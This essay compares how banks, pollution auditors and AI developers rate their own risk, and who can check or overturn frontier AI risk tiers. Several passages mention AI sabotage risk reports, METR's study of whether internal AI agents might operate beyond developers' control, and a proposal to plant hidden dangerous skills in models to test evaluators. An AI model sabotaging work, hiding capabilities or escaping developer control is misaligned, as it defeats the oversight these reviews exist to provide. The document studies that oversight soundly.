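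Suppose a bank has lent $100 million to companies for an average of two and a half years and would lose 45% of each loan that defaulted. The Basel formula for corporate loans estimates how many borrowers would default in a year so bad that only one in 1,000 is worse. It then subtracts the defaults the bank already expects, which the bank should cover through its interest rates and reserves.

| Step in the formula | Default estimate 1% | Default estimate 0.5% | Default estimate 0.25% |
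|---|---|---|---|
| Borrowers defaulting in the very bad year | 14.0% | 9.8% | 6.4% |
| After subtracting expected defaults | 13.0% | 9.3% | 6.2% |
| Loss, at 45% of each defaulted loan | 5.9% | 4.2% | 2.8% |
| Capital required, after an adjustment for the length of the loans | $7.4 million | $5.6 million | $4.0 million |
| Equivalent risk weight | 92% | 70% | 49% |

Lowering the estimate from 1% to 0.5% frees $1.8 million, or about a quarter of the required capital. On $50 billion of such loans, the same change would free about $900 million. A supervisor would struggle to catch it from one year's results, because with 200 borrowers the two estimates differ by one expected default a year.

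If a bank's risk estimate is too low, depositors, other lenders and sometimes taxpayers share the losses. The cut-off that is best for the bank can therefore differ from the one that is best for society, and the same is true for an AI developer.

### German banks' models

German banks moved to model-based capital rules at different times, so researchers could compare loans under the new and old rules. *The Limits of Model‐Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2022) used records of individual loans and found that banks systematically under-reported risk, especially those that gained more by doing so. Large banks benefited at the expense of smaller ones.

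An earlier version of the work, *The limits of model-based regulation*, reports that the banks' estimates were 0.5 to 1 percentage points below the actual default rates. Even the smaller error equals the step from 1% to 0.5% in the example. Loans made under the new rules defaulted more often and lost more money than loans made under the old rules, yet they had significantly lower risk weights.

*Risk weights, lending, and financial stability*, which also uses German credit records, found that banks' estimates were not too low for loans under the old rules, whose capital requirement did not depend on the estimate. If the banks had made an honest mistake by building their models on data from good years, those estimates should have been too low as well. The banks also charged higher interest on the loans they reported as safer. This suggests that the staff who set prices knew about risks that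 the capital models left out, though banks can charge more for other reasons.

The German evidence for self-serving ratings is the most complete, because the errors appeared where they saved capital and were larger where they saved more. Its main weakness is that banks chose whether and when to adopt the models, so the two groups of loans may have differed in ways the researchers couldn't see.

### Several banks rating the same loan

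Plosser and Santos avoided much of this problem by studying syndicated loans, in which several banks lend to one borrower together. Each bank separately estimates the borrower's chance of default, so differences between their estimates can't come from differences between borrowers.

Plosser and Santos (2018), in *Banks’ Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models*, found that banks with less capital reported lower risk for the same loans. The pattern remained after they adjusted for each bank's usual level of optimism, so consistently rosier models at some banks don't fully explain it. It was stronger for large, risky and opaque loans, where a low estimate saves more or is harder to challenge. Plosser and Santos had earlier found that banks' default estimates for a whole portfolio differed by as much as one percentage point. For the loans in the example, lowering the estimate from 1.5% to 0.5%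 would cut required capital by about a third.

The estimates of banks with little capital also explained the interest on the loans less well than other banks' estimates did. If the banks with little capital had lower estimates because they knew the borrowers better, their estimates should have explained the interest at least as well. Better knowledge is therefore an unlikely explanation, though a bank short of capital might also have less money to spend on good models.

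Banks also often disagree honestly about risk. Firestone and Rezende (2013), in *Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent?*, found that nine large US banks gave substantially different default estimates for the same loans, but only a few banks' estimates were systematically higher or lower than the others'. Using later supervisory data, Jin, Kleymenova and colleagues, in *Banking on Disagreement*, link such differences to banks' models and to their incentives or private information. A single low estimate is therefore weak evidence of bias. Plosser and Santos could detect bias only because they had many estimates and knew how much capital each bank had. Nobody can yet repeat their test on frontier AI models, because each developer assigns tiers only to its own models.

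### Trading losses that exceed the bank's estimate

For its trading, a bank reports its value at risk, the daily loss it expects to exceed on only 1% of days. A day with a larger loss counts as an exception. The bank's capital charge is its value at risk times a multiplier. Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng explain in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* that the multiplier depends on the number of exceptions in the past year. In the period they studied, it was 3 for up to four exceptions and rose in steps to 4 for ten or more.

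An honest bank with a perfect model would expect two or three exceptions in 250 trading days, but by chance it would have five or more, and so pay a penalty, in about 11% of years. If daily results follow a bell curve, a bank that reports only 90% of its true risk would expect between four and five exceptions. It would escape the penalty in about half of all years, saving 10% of its charge each time. Even when caught, it would have paid the lower charge until then. The penalty is therefore a fairly weak deterrent to small understatements.

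Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017) found in *The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk* that exceptions rose substantially in the quarter after a bank's equity capital fell, when the bank had more reason to save what was left. Their 2014 draft estimated that there were three times as many exceptions after a fall of one standard deviation. Under-reporting was worse at banks with large trading operations and when the whole financial system was under stress.

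The link with stress could arise without deliberate under-reporting. A model built on calm markets will fail when markets become turbulent, and the same turbulence could reduce a bank's equity and cause exceptions a few weeks later. Begley and colleagues therefore also used a point in the Basel rules where the expected benefit of under-reporting changes abruptly. The effects of market turbulence should not change abruptly at that point, but the reporting of a bank trying to save capital might. This makes their evidence of a motive considerably stronger than the count of exceptions alone.

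Supervisors don't have to prove a motive to apply the penalty. Global Trading's *JP Morgan slapped with capital penalty after banks lose $631m* reports that JP Morgan had to hold billions more in capital for market risk after US tariffs disrupted markets in April 2025. US banks had more exceptions that quarter than in any since 2021, although their trading revenues reached a record. In such a market, the penalty can fall on banks that didn't mean to underestimate their risk. It is still useful, because a bank whose model keeps underestimating losses needs more capital whatever the reason.

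Stricter rules can also backfire. In work hosted by the European Central Bank, Sizova studied a change to US rules that was meant to capture market risk better. After the change, banks reported lower risk and under-reported it more often. A stricter rule can increase the capital a bank saves by understating its risk, so it needs to come with a check on the bank's numbers.

### A limit on what the model can save

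The output floor is a simpler remedy. A bank still calculates its risk-weighted assets with its own models, but it also calculates them with the regulator's standard weights. If the models' total is less than 72.5% of the standard total, the bank must use 72.5% of the standard total instead.

CEPS's *Do Not Blame Basel* (2026) explains why regulators wanted the floor. Several studies by the Basel Committee, which writes the international rules, had found that banks' risk-weighted assets differed partly for reasons unrelated to their portfolios, so investors and supervisors could not safely compare banks' capital ratios. The floor limits these differences without banning the models or requiring proof that a bank was dishonest.

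In the example, suppose the standard weight is 100%, as it is for many companies without a credit rating, and that the bank has no other business. The floor is then a weight of 72.5%, or $5.8 million of capital. If the bank lowers its default estimate from 1% to 0.5%, it needs $5.8 million instead of the $5.6 million it would need without the floor. Lowering the estimate further to 0.25% saves nothing more. But the bank still needs $1.6 million less than it would with the 1% estimate, so the floor reduces the reward for under-rating without removing it.

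Banks object that the floor makes capital less sensitive to real risk. If the 0.25% estimate is correct, the bank must hold nearly 50% more capital than the formula requires. It could then lend to riskier borrowers, who pay more interest, and let its default rate rise to about 0.55% without needing any more capital. A floor meant to make banks safer would therefore reward the bank for taking more risk, and it might make loans more expensive for the bank's safest customers.

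This cost is real, and it falls hardest on banks that have safe loans and estimate their risk honestly. But the objection depends on low estimates usually reflecting low risk, and the German and syndicated-loan studies give good reason to doubt that they do. Once the floor applies, a bank also gains nothing from understating risk further, though it has less reason to improve its model. Supervisors could reduce the cost by making the standard weights more precise instead of lowering the floor.

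The floor matters most in Europe, where large banks rely heavily on their models. According to *Revised Basel output floor to bind 41% of European banks*, an earlier Basel Committee estimate, the floor would be the binding constraint for 41% of sampled European banks but only 6% of those in the Americas. European banks therefore have more to gain from weakening it, and they can cite US plans to argue for doing so.

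| Jurisdiction | Output floor in early December 2026 | What comes next |
|---|---|---|
| EU | In force since January 2025 and set at 55% for 2026 | Planned to reach 72.5% in 2030, with banks lobbying to weaken it |
| UK | Final rules published in January 2026, not yet in force | Starts on 1 January 2027 and reaches its full level in 2030 |
| US | None in the March 2026 proposal | Federal Reserve vote expected in December |

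The European Commission reopened the subject in a 2026 consultation on whether EU banks can compete. *EU weighs response to US dropping Basel capital floors* reports that EU regulators were also debating how to respond to the US, and whether the American departure from Basel was substantive or only formal.

The UK has kept the floor but moved slowly. A&O Shearman's *Prudential regulation in 2026* says the latest one-year delay was meant to allow time for US plans to become clearer. Under the current timetable in KPMG's *Basel 3.1*, the new rules for banks' own trading models start in January 2028. Eurofi's *Divergent global implementation of Basel 3* (2026) adds that this extra year leaves time to align them with the US.

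In the US, the Federal Reserve's board voted 6–1 for its proposals in March. Regulators expected them to modestly reduce the total capital in the banking system, according to Freshfields' *Basel III Endgame Take Two*. On 1 December, Schroeder (2026) reported in *Bowman* that the Fed's head of supervision expected a final vote by the end of the month.

CEPS argues that the proposal is no precedent for a weaker European floor, because it would also remove most of the advanced model-based approaches. For loans, this is a good argument. A bank that has to use standard weights can't lower its capital requirement by changing a default estimate, so a floor isn't needed to prevent that.

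The argument is weaker for trading. Bloomberg Law's *US Twist on Bank Trading Rules Fuels Parity Demands in EU* (2026) reports that the US would adopt Basel's new trading rules without the floor for banks' markets businesses. Those rules still allow internal models, so the proposal would omit the floor in the part of banking where Begley and colleagues found that banks under-reported risk.

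## An experiment in Gujarat that changed who chose and paid the auditors

In a field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, researchers randomly assigned factories either to keep choosing and paying their own pollution auditors or to accept auditors whom someone else chose and paid. Researchers studying banks and rating agencies could not assign incentives at random.

*Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports the results. The trial ran in 2009 and 2010 and covered 473 plants, mostly textile factories, in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat.

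### The audits before the trial

Gujarat's High Court created the audit scheme in 1996 because government inspections were failing to enforce pollution limits. Every year, each heavily polluting plant had to hire an auditor, who visited three times, measured the pollution and sent a report to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, the state regulator. The scheme had safeguards on paper. The board recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose its licence.

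But plants could still shop for a lenient auditor. They paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480), well below the estimated cost of a full audit, so auditors were evidently skipping some of the measurements. The board considered the reports unreliable and gave them little more than a formal review. Manufacturers went to court to end the scheme, complaining that the board never used the reports. They lost in 2010, according to a Harvard Kennedy School teaching case (2016), and the court ordered the board not to let the data "collect dust in the archives of the office".

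### What the researchers changed

For each of the 233 plants in the treatment group, the researchers picked an auditor at random and paid them a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, whatever they reported. Staff from independent engineering colleges then made unannounced visits, typically about ten days later, to repeat a random 20% of the readings in the same places and with the same methods. Checking even 20% is a strong deterrent, because an auditor who invents ten readings has an 89% chance of having at least one repeated (1 − 0.8^10), if each reading is chosen independently.

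In the second year, pay also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat measurements. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

The other 240 plants stayed under the usual system. Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated measurements at some of these plants without warning the auditors, so the researchers could compare reported and actual pollution in both groups.

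### Reports just below the limit

The false reporting was easiest to see for particles from boiler chimneys, which had a legal limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit, while the repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors reported 73% of plants as being between 75% and 100% of the limit, but the repeat measurements found 19% in that range.

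The auditors' readings bunched below the limit, but the repeat measurements did not. Bunching alone would not prove dishonesty, because plants might spend just enough on pollution control to comply, or a friendly regulator might set the limit where most plants already were. In either case, the true readings would have bunched too. The repeat measurements also showed more very clean plants than the auditors had reported, which makes sense if auditors were writing down a safe number without measuring anything.

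| Measure | Usual system | Treatment group |
|---|---|---|
| Particles: auditors' readings just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Particles: repeat readings just below the limit | 19% | 14% |
| All pollutants: excess of readings that auditors reported as legal | 29 percentage points | About 5 points |
| All pollutants: average under-reporting, in standard deviations | 0.30 | About 0.09 |

A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary. Biochemical oxygen demand, one of the water pollutants, had a standard deviation of 203 milligrams per litre at plants whose wastewater received no further treatment. Under-reporting it by 0.30 standard deviations would hide about 61 milligrams per litre, twice the legal limit of 30.

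The reforms therefore removed about 80% of the false reports of compliance and 70% of the average under-reporting, but auditors still reported too many plants as just below the limit. About 30% of plants filed no report in a given year, which could have distorted the comparison. When Duflo and colleagues adjusted for the kinds of plant that tended not to file, the estimated fall in false reports of compliance was still 19 percentage points, compared with 23 before the adjustment.

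Some audit firms worked for both groups at once, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading within the legal limit at a treatment plant than at a control plant. This is the best evidence that the incentives mattered and that the trial hadn't just attracted more honest firms.

### Effects on pollution

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at both groups of plants. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the treatment group. The reduction was mostly in water pollution, and the effect on air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

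A few extremely dirty control plants account for part of the difference. Capping the highest readings cuts the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14, which is still narrowly statistically significant. The researchers preferred the larger figure because those plants had a record of violations and high readings for other pollutants.

The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than three percentage points, which could be chance. Honest reports led the worst polluters to clean up, but not most other violators, probably because the board was much more likely to punish extreme violations. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases when a reading was up to one and a half times the limit, but in more than 70% when it was over ten times the limit.

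Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the benefits at $7,300 per plant and the costs at $1,300. They warn that these figures rest on strong assumptions and that the effect could fade over a longer period if, for example, the people repeating the measurements began to collude with the auditors.

### Which part of the package worked

The trial was too small to test each change separately, so it shows only that the whole package worked. The parts also depend on each other. If nobody checks the readings, a plant can undo random assignment by paying its auditor on the side, and checks do little if an auditor still wins its next job through a reputation for leniency.

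Higher pay alone is an unlikely explanation. Auditors received about 21,000 rupees more per audit than under the usual system, but travelling to the plant and analysing the samples would have cost about 26,000. An auditor who had been doing neither would have earned more by keeping the extra fee and continuing to invent readings. The accuracy bonus would not have covered the cost by itself, because moving from the bottom quarter to the top half was worth 17,500 rupees. Auditors may also have feared losing future work.

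Some separate evidence suggests that the bonus helped. Reported pollution at treatment plants had been falling during the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the control group when the bonus began. This comparison is weaker than the main one because the researchers did not assign the bonus at random. They had also applied the scoring formula to each auditor's first-year readings to show how it worked, so some auditors may have improved because they learned that their readings were being scored.

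Italy provides a partial test of random assignment. Between 2012 and 2015, as auditors' terms expired, it stopped letting mayors choose who audited their towns' budgets and assigned auditors at random instead. *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs* (Vannutelli, 2022) compared towns that had switched with towns still waiting, and found that budget surpluses rose by 8% and debt repayments by 9%. The reform did not include Gujarat's repeat measurements or accuracy bonus, but it almost eliminated reappointments, which a mayor could have used to reward a friendly auditor.

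This suggests that assignment can help without the rest of the package. However, the study measured towns' finances, not the accuracy of the auditors' reports, and Italian auditors also advise on the budget as a town prepares it. The reform was partly reversed in 2019, when large municipalities won back the power to appoint the head of their audit committee.

### Adoption in Gujarat and across India

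The Gujarat board adopted much of what the trial had tested. 3ie, which funds evaluations of development programmes and helped pay for this one, reports in *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* that the board approved changes in 2012 and issued a revised scheme in January 2015 that cited the study. J-PAL, a research network that includes the study's authors, reports in *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* that the new guidelines require random assignment of auditors and a second check of their work. According to a grant summary on Grantome, the state also began paying for all the audits centrally.

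These accounts come from organisations with a stake in the study's success, and adoption does not show that the statewide scheme works as well as the trial did. Testing that would take another round of unannounced measurements.

The national government has copied only part of the design. Its Environment Audit Rules, issued in August 2025, assign auditors at random and bar them from auditing companies with which they have financial ties. But the rules leave payment to later guidelines and do not address the conflict of interest that payment can create, as Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) points out. If an auditor and a government official disagree, the official's report prevails, according to LiveLaw's *Green Audits*. This would be a poor substitute for repeat measurements if the official had not taken any.

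### Would it work for AI ratings?

A public body could copy the Gujarat design by assigning each new model an evaluator at random, paying the evaluator a fixed fee from a pooled fund, and having a second evaluator repeat some of the tests. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) cite the trial as one of the few studies of alternatives to payment by the audited company. They suggest that insurers, a regulator's fund or an industry levy could pay AI auditors, but they do not think the evidence is good enough to recommend any one of these options.

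Pooled payment is the easiest part to transfer, but it would leave AI evaluators dependent on developers for access. Brundage and colleagues warn that an evaluator may avoid unwelcome findings to keep access to the next model. In Gujarat, the law required plants to submit audits, and the engineering colleges could arrive unannounced and sample chimney emissions. But a frontier model runs on the developer's own computers, and a good test may need internal records and a version of the model that does not refuse dangerous requests. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) found in *Outsider Oversight* that every audit system they surveyed in other fields had a way to get confidential information, while outsiders examining AI products struggled to get it. A legal right of access may therefore matter more for AI than who pays the evaluator.

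Private auditors appointed by a public body might still lack that access. *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (2024) predicts that they would have fewer conflicts of interest, but possibly less access than the public body itself. It also predicts delays from the extra bureaucracy.

Repeat checks are harder to transfer to AI evaluation. A second evaluator can rerun a test to find out whether the first reported the score honestly, but if both use the same poor set-up, they will agree and may both be wrong. If the second has better tools and draws out more of the model's abilities, the gap between their scores may reflect skill rather than dishonesty. Paying evaluators to match each other, as Gujarat paid auditors to match the colleges that rechecked their readings, could discourage them from trying new methods.

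A regulator would also be slow to detect a moderate bias in AI ratings, because there are so few frontier models. Suppose an evaluator is biased by 0.30 standard deviations, as Gujarat's auditors were, and the difference between its result and a repeat result varies by one standard deviation from case to case. The regulator would need nearly 90 independent pairs of results for an 80% chance of detecting the bias at the usual 5% significance level. Gujarat could collect that many from a few dozen plants, but at ten AI ratings a year it would take almost nine years. A single AI rating just below a threshold, such as Anthropic's estimate that AI had slightly less than doubled the pace of its progress, also cannot show the bunching that exposed Gujarat's auditors.

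Because there are few models, a regulator could afford to repeat every important assessment instead of one in five.

Random assignment also needs a large enough pool of evaluators. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the trial's first year, all doing much the same job. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on independent safety evaluation of frontier AI, and many experts in the field own shares in the companies they would assess. Evaluators also specialise, so after excluding those with the wrong skills or a conflict of interest, a regulator might have only one or two left.

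Italy's experience is somewhat encouraging, because almost 14,000 new auditors joined the pool after the reform. But they were already experienced accountants, and there is no comparable reserve of people who can test whether a model can help with biological weapons. Vannutelli also found larger benefits where auditors had more expertise, so choosing a less skilled evaluator to gain independence could reduce the benefit. A regulator could instead assign each developer an evaluator for several years, as Duflo and colleagues suggest for complex fields where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business.

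They also mention a theoretical proposal that may suit AI better than repeat measurements. Whoever commissions the audit secretly changes something and sees whether the auditor reports it. A regulator could train an AI model to have a known dangerous skill, or to hide one, and then give the model to evaluators. Since the regulator would know the right answer, it could tell a careless or lenient evaluator from an honest one who had used a different method. An evaluator that passed might still miss a skill nobody had thought to plant. The regulator would also need a capable model to train, which it might have to get from a developer.

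## Who can check or overturn an AI developer's rating

AI developers assign their own risk tiers, and at the end of 2026 no outside body can simply replace a tier it thinks is wrong. The European Union comes closest, because its AI Office can order a developer to add safeguards or withdraw a model regardless of the tier the developer chose. Other outsiders can test the model, read the developer's reasoning or publish their disagreement, but the developer decides how to respond. Boeing formally had less freedom than AI developers do, because the employees who certified the 737 MAX acted for a regulator that could overrule them.

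| Arrangement | Who assigns the tier | Who sees the evidence | Who can raise the tier | What a wrong tier costs the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal process | OpenAI's leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | Staff, leadership and a board committee, plus any outside experts OpenAI invites | Leadership or the board | No set penalty |
| Anthropic's Risk Reports | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | At least 200 employees, the board, the Long-Term Benefit Trust and sometimes outside reviewers | The same two officers. The board and Trust must approve some reports | No set penalty |
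| California's SB 53 | The developer | The public sees summaries. The state receives incident reports and summaries of internal risks | Nobody outside | Up to $1 million per violation, but an honest mistake may not be one |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The developer | Much the same, plus a new state office | Nobody outside | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
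| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | The developer | The AI Office and, in most cases, outside evaluators | The AI Office can impose safeguards without changing the tier | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU rule on high-risk uses | The provider | National authorities, on request | National authorities | The duties it avoided, plus a fine if it misclassified the system to avoid them |
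| UK and US government testing | The developer | Government testers, as far as the developer allows | Nobody outside | Possible embarrassment |
| METR's reviews of Anthropic | Anthropic | METR | Nobody outside | Public criticism |
| White House Accord | The developer | An outside auditor and a board committee | Nobody outside | No set penalty |

### Checks inside the company

OpenAI's board can reverse its leadership's decision on a rating, but the directors depend largely on what the company's staff tell them. Under the governance framework that OpenAI wrote for California and EU law, the company "may" ask independent evaluators to test a model or advise the Safety Advisory Group, but is not required to. It commits to recording why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and what could make that reasoning out of date. A later investigator could use this record to tell an honest mistake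 from an excuse invented afterwards.

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve each Risk Report before sending it to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The board and the Trust must also approve the report only if Anthropic's case for going ahead rests heavily on the argument that rivals' models are already dangerous. Requiring their approval in this case is sensible, because a company can make that argument about almost any model.

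Anthropic also promises to show the full report to at least 200 employees, who can report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously. Many of them know enough to notice a bad rating. But they work for the company, and probably own equity in it, so their interests are similar to those of the people who assigned the tier.

### California and New York

SB 53 covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they decide whether a model has reached a dangerous level of capability. The law does not set the tiers or specify which tier a model belongs in.

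The law also does not require an outside evaluation. When a large developer releases a model, it must summarise its risk assessment and disclose the extent to which outside evaluators were involved, but it could comply by reporting that none were. An earlier version of the bill would have required annual audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement.

The state gets some information that the public does not. Developers send California's emergency services office summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. A developer that redacts its published documents must keep the originals for five years, so an investigator could compare the two.

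Only the Attorney General can seek penalties under SB 53. A developer can violate the law by departing from its own framework or by making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk. A statement about risk is not a violation if it was honest and reasonable when the developer made it. A developer that followed its framework but rated a model's risk too low may therefore face no penalty. The Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex relied on the duty to follow the framework and did not dispute the model's tier.

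The maximum penalty is also small compared with the cost of safeguards. In the earlier example, a guaranteed $1 million penalty for under-rating would lower the developer's cut-off for choosing the higher tier only from 50 / (50 + 100), or 33.3%, to 50 / (50 + 101), or 33.1%. The law probably influences developers mainly through publicity and the legal risk of being caught in a false statement.

California's definition of catastrophic risk starts at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. OpenAI uses similar figures in its governance framework, far below the hundreds of billions of dollars in its Preparedness Framework. Yet the upper two cyber tiers in the governance framework repeat the Preparedness Framework's High and Critical definitions almost word for word, so OpenAI has not lowered the level of ability that triggers its safeguards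 to match the lower level of harm. An attack that causes $1 billion in damage should be a good deal easier than one that causes a hundred times as much, so it is doubtful that a model needs much the same abilities for both, as OpenAI may believe.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to bring it close to California's law. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them and publish annual reports. The office could build expertise that an attorney general's staff lack, though it will not assign risk tiers either.

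### The European Union's stronger powers

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Meta refused to sign it that summer, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Developers that don't sign must still comply with the Act and show their compliance in some other way.

A signatory sets its own risk tiers for each serious danger. It must define these tiers by measurable capabilities and include at least one that the model has not reached. It then compares the model with the tiers, allows a safety margin, and decides whether the risk is acceptable. It sends its framework and a report on each model to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.

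The Code also calls for independent outside evaluators, whom the developer chooses. A developer can do without them if it cannot find qualified ones after a proper search, or if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process. The second exception saves needless work on minor updates, but a developer that underestimates a new model's risk may wrongly apply the exception and so avoid the evaluators who might have corrected the mistake.

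Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to enforce the Act's rules for these models. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, with access to the source code if necessary. If it finds a serious risk, the Commission can require safeguards, restrict the model, or order the developer to withdraw it from the European market. Officials therefore need to show only that the safeguards are inadequate for the risk, without settling whether the model is High or Critical.

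The Commission can directly overturn one basic classification, which is whether a model poses systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations does, and this brings the extra safety duties. A developer can argue that its model is an exception, but the Commission can reject the argument. It can also designate a model below that threshold as posing systemic risk. The developer still controls the finer tiers in its own framework.

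The possible fine is large enough to affect a developer's choice. For a developer with annual sales of $30 billion, the maximum fine of 3% is $900 million. If under-rating a model carries a one-in-ten chance of that fine, the expected cost of under-rating rises by $90 million, and the developer's cut-off in the example falls from 33% to 50 / (50 + 190), or about 21%. That is still far above the 1% that would be best for society, but the change is much larger than the one from California's penalty.

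These powers are weakest for models that stay inside a company, because the Act mainly covers models that a developer puts on the European market. For example, European officials would have had more trouble using these powers on the research model behind most of the Hugging Face intrusion than on GPT-5.6 Sol. California's summaries of internal risk partly fill the gap, but they may not contain enough information to check a rating.

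### A rule that lets authorities correct the provider

Another part of the AI Act lets authorities overturn a provider's own classification, but it covers the uses of AI systems rather than the capabilities of frontier models.

The Act lists uses that are normally high-risk, including hiring, credit scoring and some police work. A provider can decide that a listed system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk to people's health, safety or rights, for example because it does only a narrow procedural task. A program that sorts job applications by file type might qualify, but one that ranks applicants would not. A listed system that profiles people is always high-risk.

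The provider must document its reasons and register the system in a public database. If a national authority disagrees, it can evaluate the system, reclassify it and order the provider to meet the high-risk requirements. The provider also faces a fine if it misclassified the system to avoid those requirements.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed dropping the registration duty for these systems and postponing the high-risk rules. In May 2026, negotiators for the member states and the European Parliament agreed to keep the registration duty but postpone the rules for the listed uses until December 2027. Without registration, an authority may not know about a classification that it should correct.

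Under the same design, a developer of frontier models would have to register every decision to place a model below a threshold and give its reasons, and a regulator could reverse the decision. Reviewing these decisions would be harder than judging a hiring tool, because an official can often tell from a description what a hiring tool does but may need weeks of testing to find out what a frontier model can do.

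### Government testers without a veto

The UK AI Security Institute and its US counterpart, CAISI, are government-funded and test some frontier models before release under voluntary agreements with developers. Both tested GPT-5.3-Codex, and the UK institute later measured how far GPT-5.6 Sol could get in simulated attacks on company networks. In each case the testers described what the model could do, and OpenAI decided which risk tier to assign.

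A public tester is useful even without formal power over ratings, because it can run the same test on models from several developers and doesn't need any of them as a customer. Private evaluators may also be unable to assess some dangers. OpenAI acknowledges that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting, so only a government could properly check a developer's claim that its model is harmless in that area.

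But the testers still depend on developers for access. In June 2026, President Trump issued an order creating a US framework for reviewing models before release, and it is voluntary too. A developer that expects a bad result could therefore decline the review or limit what the testers see. Trump had revoked President Biden's AI order, which imposed duties on developers, 17 months earlier (PPC Land, 2026). According to EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026), the new order's aims include protecting government and private systems from attack and reducing burdensome regulation.

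### What METR concluded about Anthropic's ratings

METR has gone further than the government institutes by publicly judging whether Anthropic's ratings were justified. Its first such review was the *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), for which Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts.

| What METR reviewed | Anthropic's claim | METR's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
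| Sabotage report on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, 2025 | Risk very low but not negligible | Broadly agreed |
| Sabotage report on Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Risk very low | Broadly agreed, but wanted more analysis in places |
| Automated research section, February 2026 | Risk very low | Agreed about the risk, but found that the report did not adequately support the claim |
| Automated research section, August 2026 | Threshold not met | Risk low, but the threshold plausibly already crossed |

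METR did not reject the overall level of risk in any of these reviews. Anthropic's ratings may have been right, or METR may have been too lenient, and four agreements are not enough to tell which. METR's criticisms, especially those in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), are some evidence against leniency, because a reviewer that only wanted to please Anthropic would have had little reason to publish them.

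The reviews also led Anthropic to change its reports. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that the evidence on Opus 4.6 was generally clear but thin in places. Three weeks later, Anthropic gave METR a revised version, which METR (2026) also reviewed. In May, METR published a second review of the automated research section to cover changes Anthropic was planning. Prompting revisions is a much weaker power than overturning a rating, but a public argument is easier for the next reader to check after it has been through a round of criticism.

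These reviews mostly tested Anthropic's reasoning and took its facts as given. After the 2025 pilot, METR acknowledged that it had assumed Anthropic was answering many questions in good faith, and that its methods would not be robust against a developer trying to game the review. An unredacted report does not remove this problem, since a company can leave a fact out of that version too.

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a month-long pilot assessment for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which examined whether AI agents inside the companies might start operating beyond their developers' control. METR could compare the four companies' practices, whereas someone reviewing one company's report would have to judge that company's practices in isolation. METR was able to publish all the information that was important to its conclusions, except where it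 noted otherwise.

### When outside review becomes compulsory

Most of these reviews were voluntary. Anthropic's policy requires an outside review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a model past the automated research threshold and leaves out so much that outsiders can't judge the risk. Anthropic itself decides whether a model is past that threshold, so rating a model too low could also remove the requirement for a review that might have exposed the error.

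Anthropic partly fixed this in April 2026 by letting the Long-Term Benefit Trust request a review at any time and approve the choice of reviewers, as Anthropic's record of policy changes shows. The Trust did not use this power for the August report, according to thezvi, which urged the Trust to use it next time. METR still reviewed the report's section on automated research.

This changed on 10 November, when Anthropic declared the threshold met. The next Risk Report is due by February 2027, and it should now need a full outside review if Anthropic redacts it heavily. The policy ties this requirement to a model that crosses the threshold, but Anthropic's announcement was about its overall rate of progress and did not name a model. This could be a loophole. Anthropic would find it hard to defend using it to avoid a review, but the policy would be clearer without the distinction.

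Under the full procedure, reviewers get the report within a week of the board receiving it and are asked to comment publicly within 30 days. They assess the reasoning and whether the redactions are fair. Anthropic can stop them revealing confidential information, but it cannot otherwise limit what they publish, including complaints about how it treated them. It prefers that reviewers finish before the board considers the report but doesn't yet require this, so a review may arrive after the company has acted on the rating.

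### Access in exchange for secrecy

In October 2026 Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the aim is to close the gap between what the company knows about its systems and what evaluators know. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees received company equipment and workspace in Anthropic's offices. This access addresses much of the worry that a developer will show evaluators only what it wants them to see.

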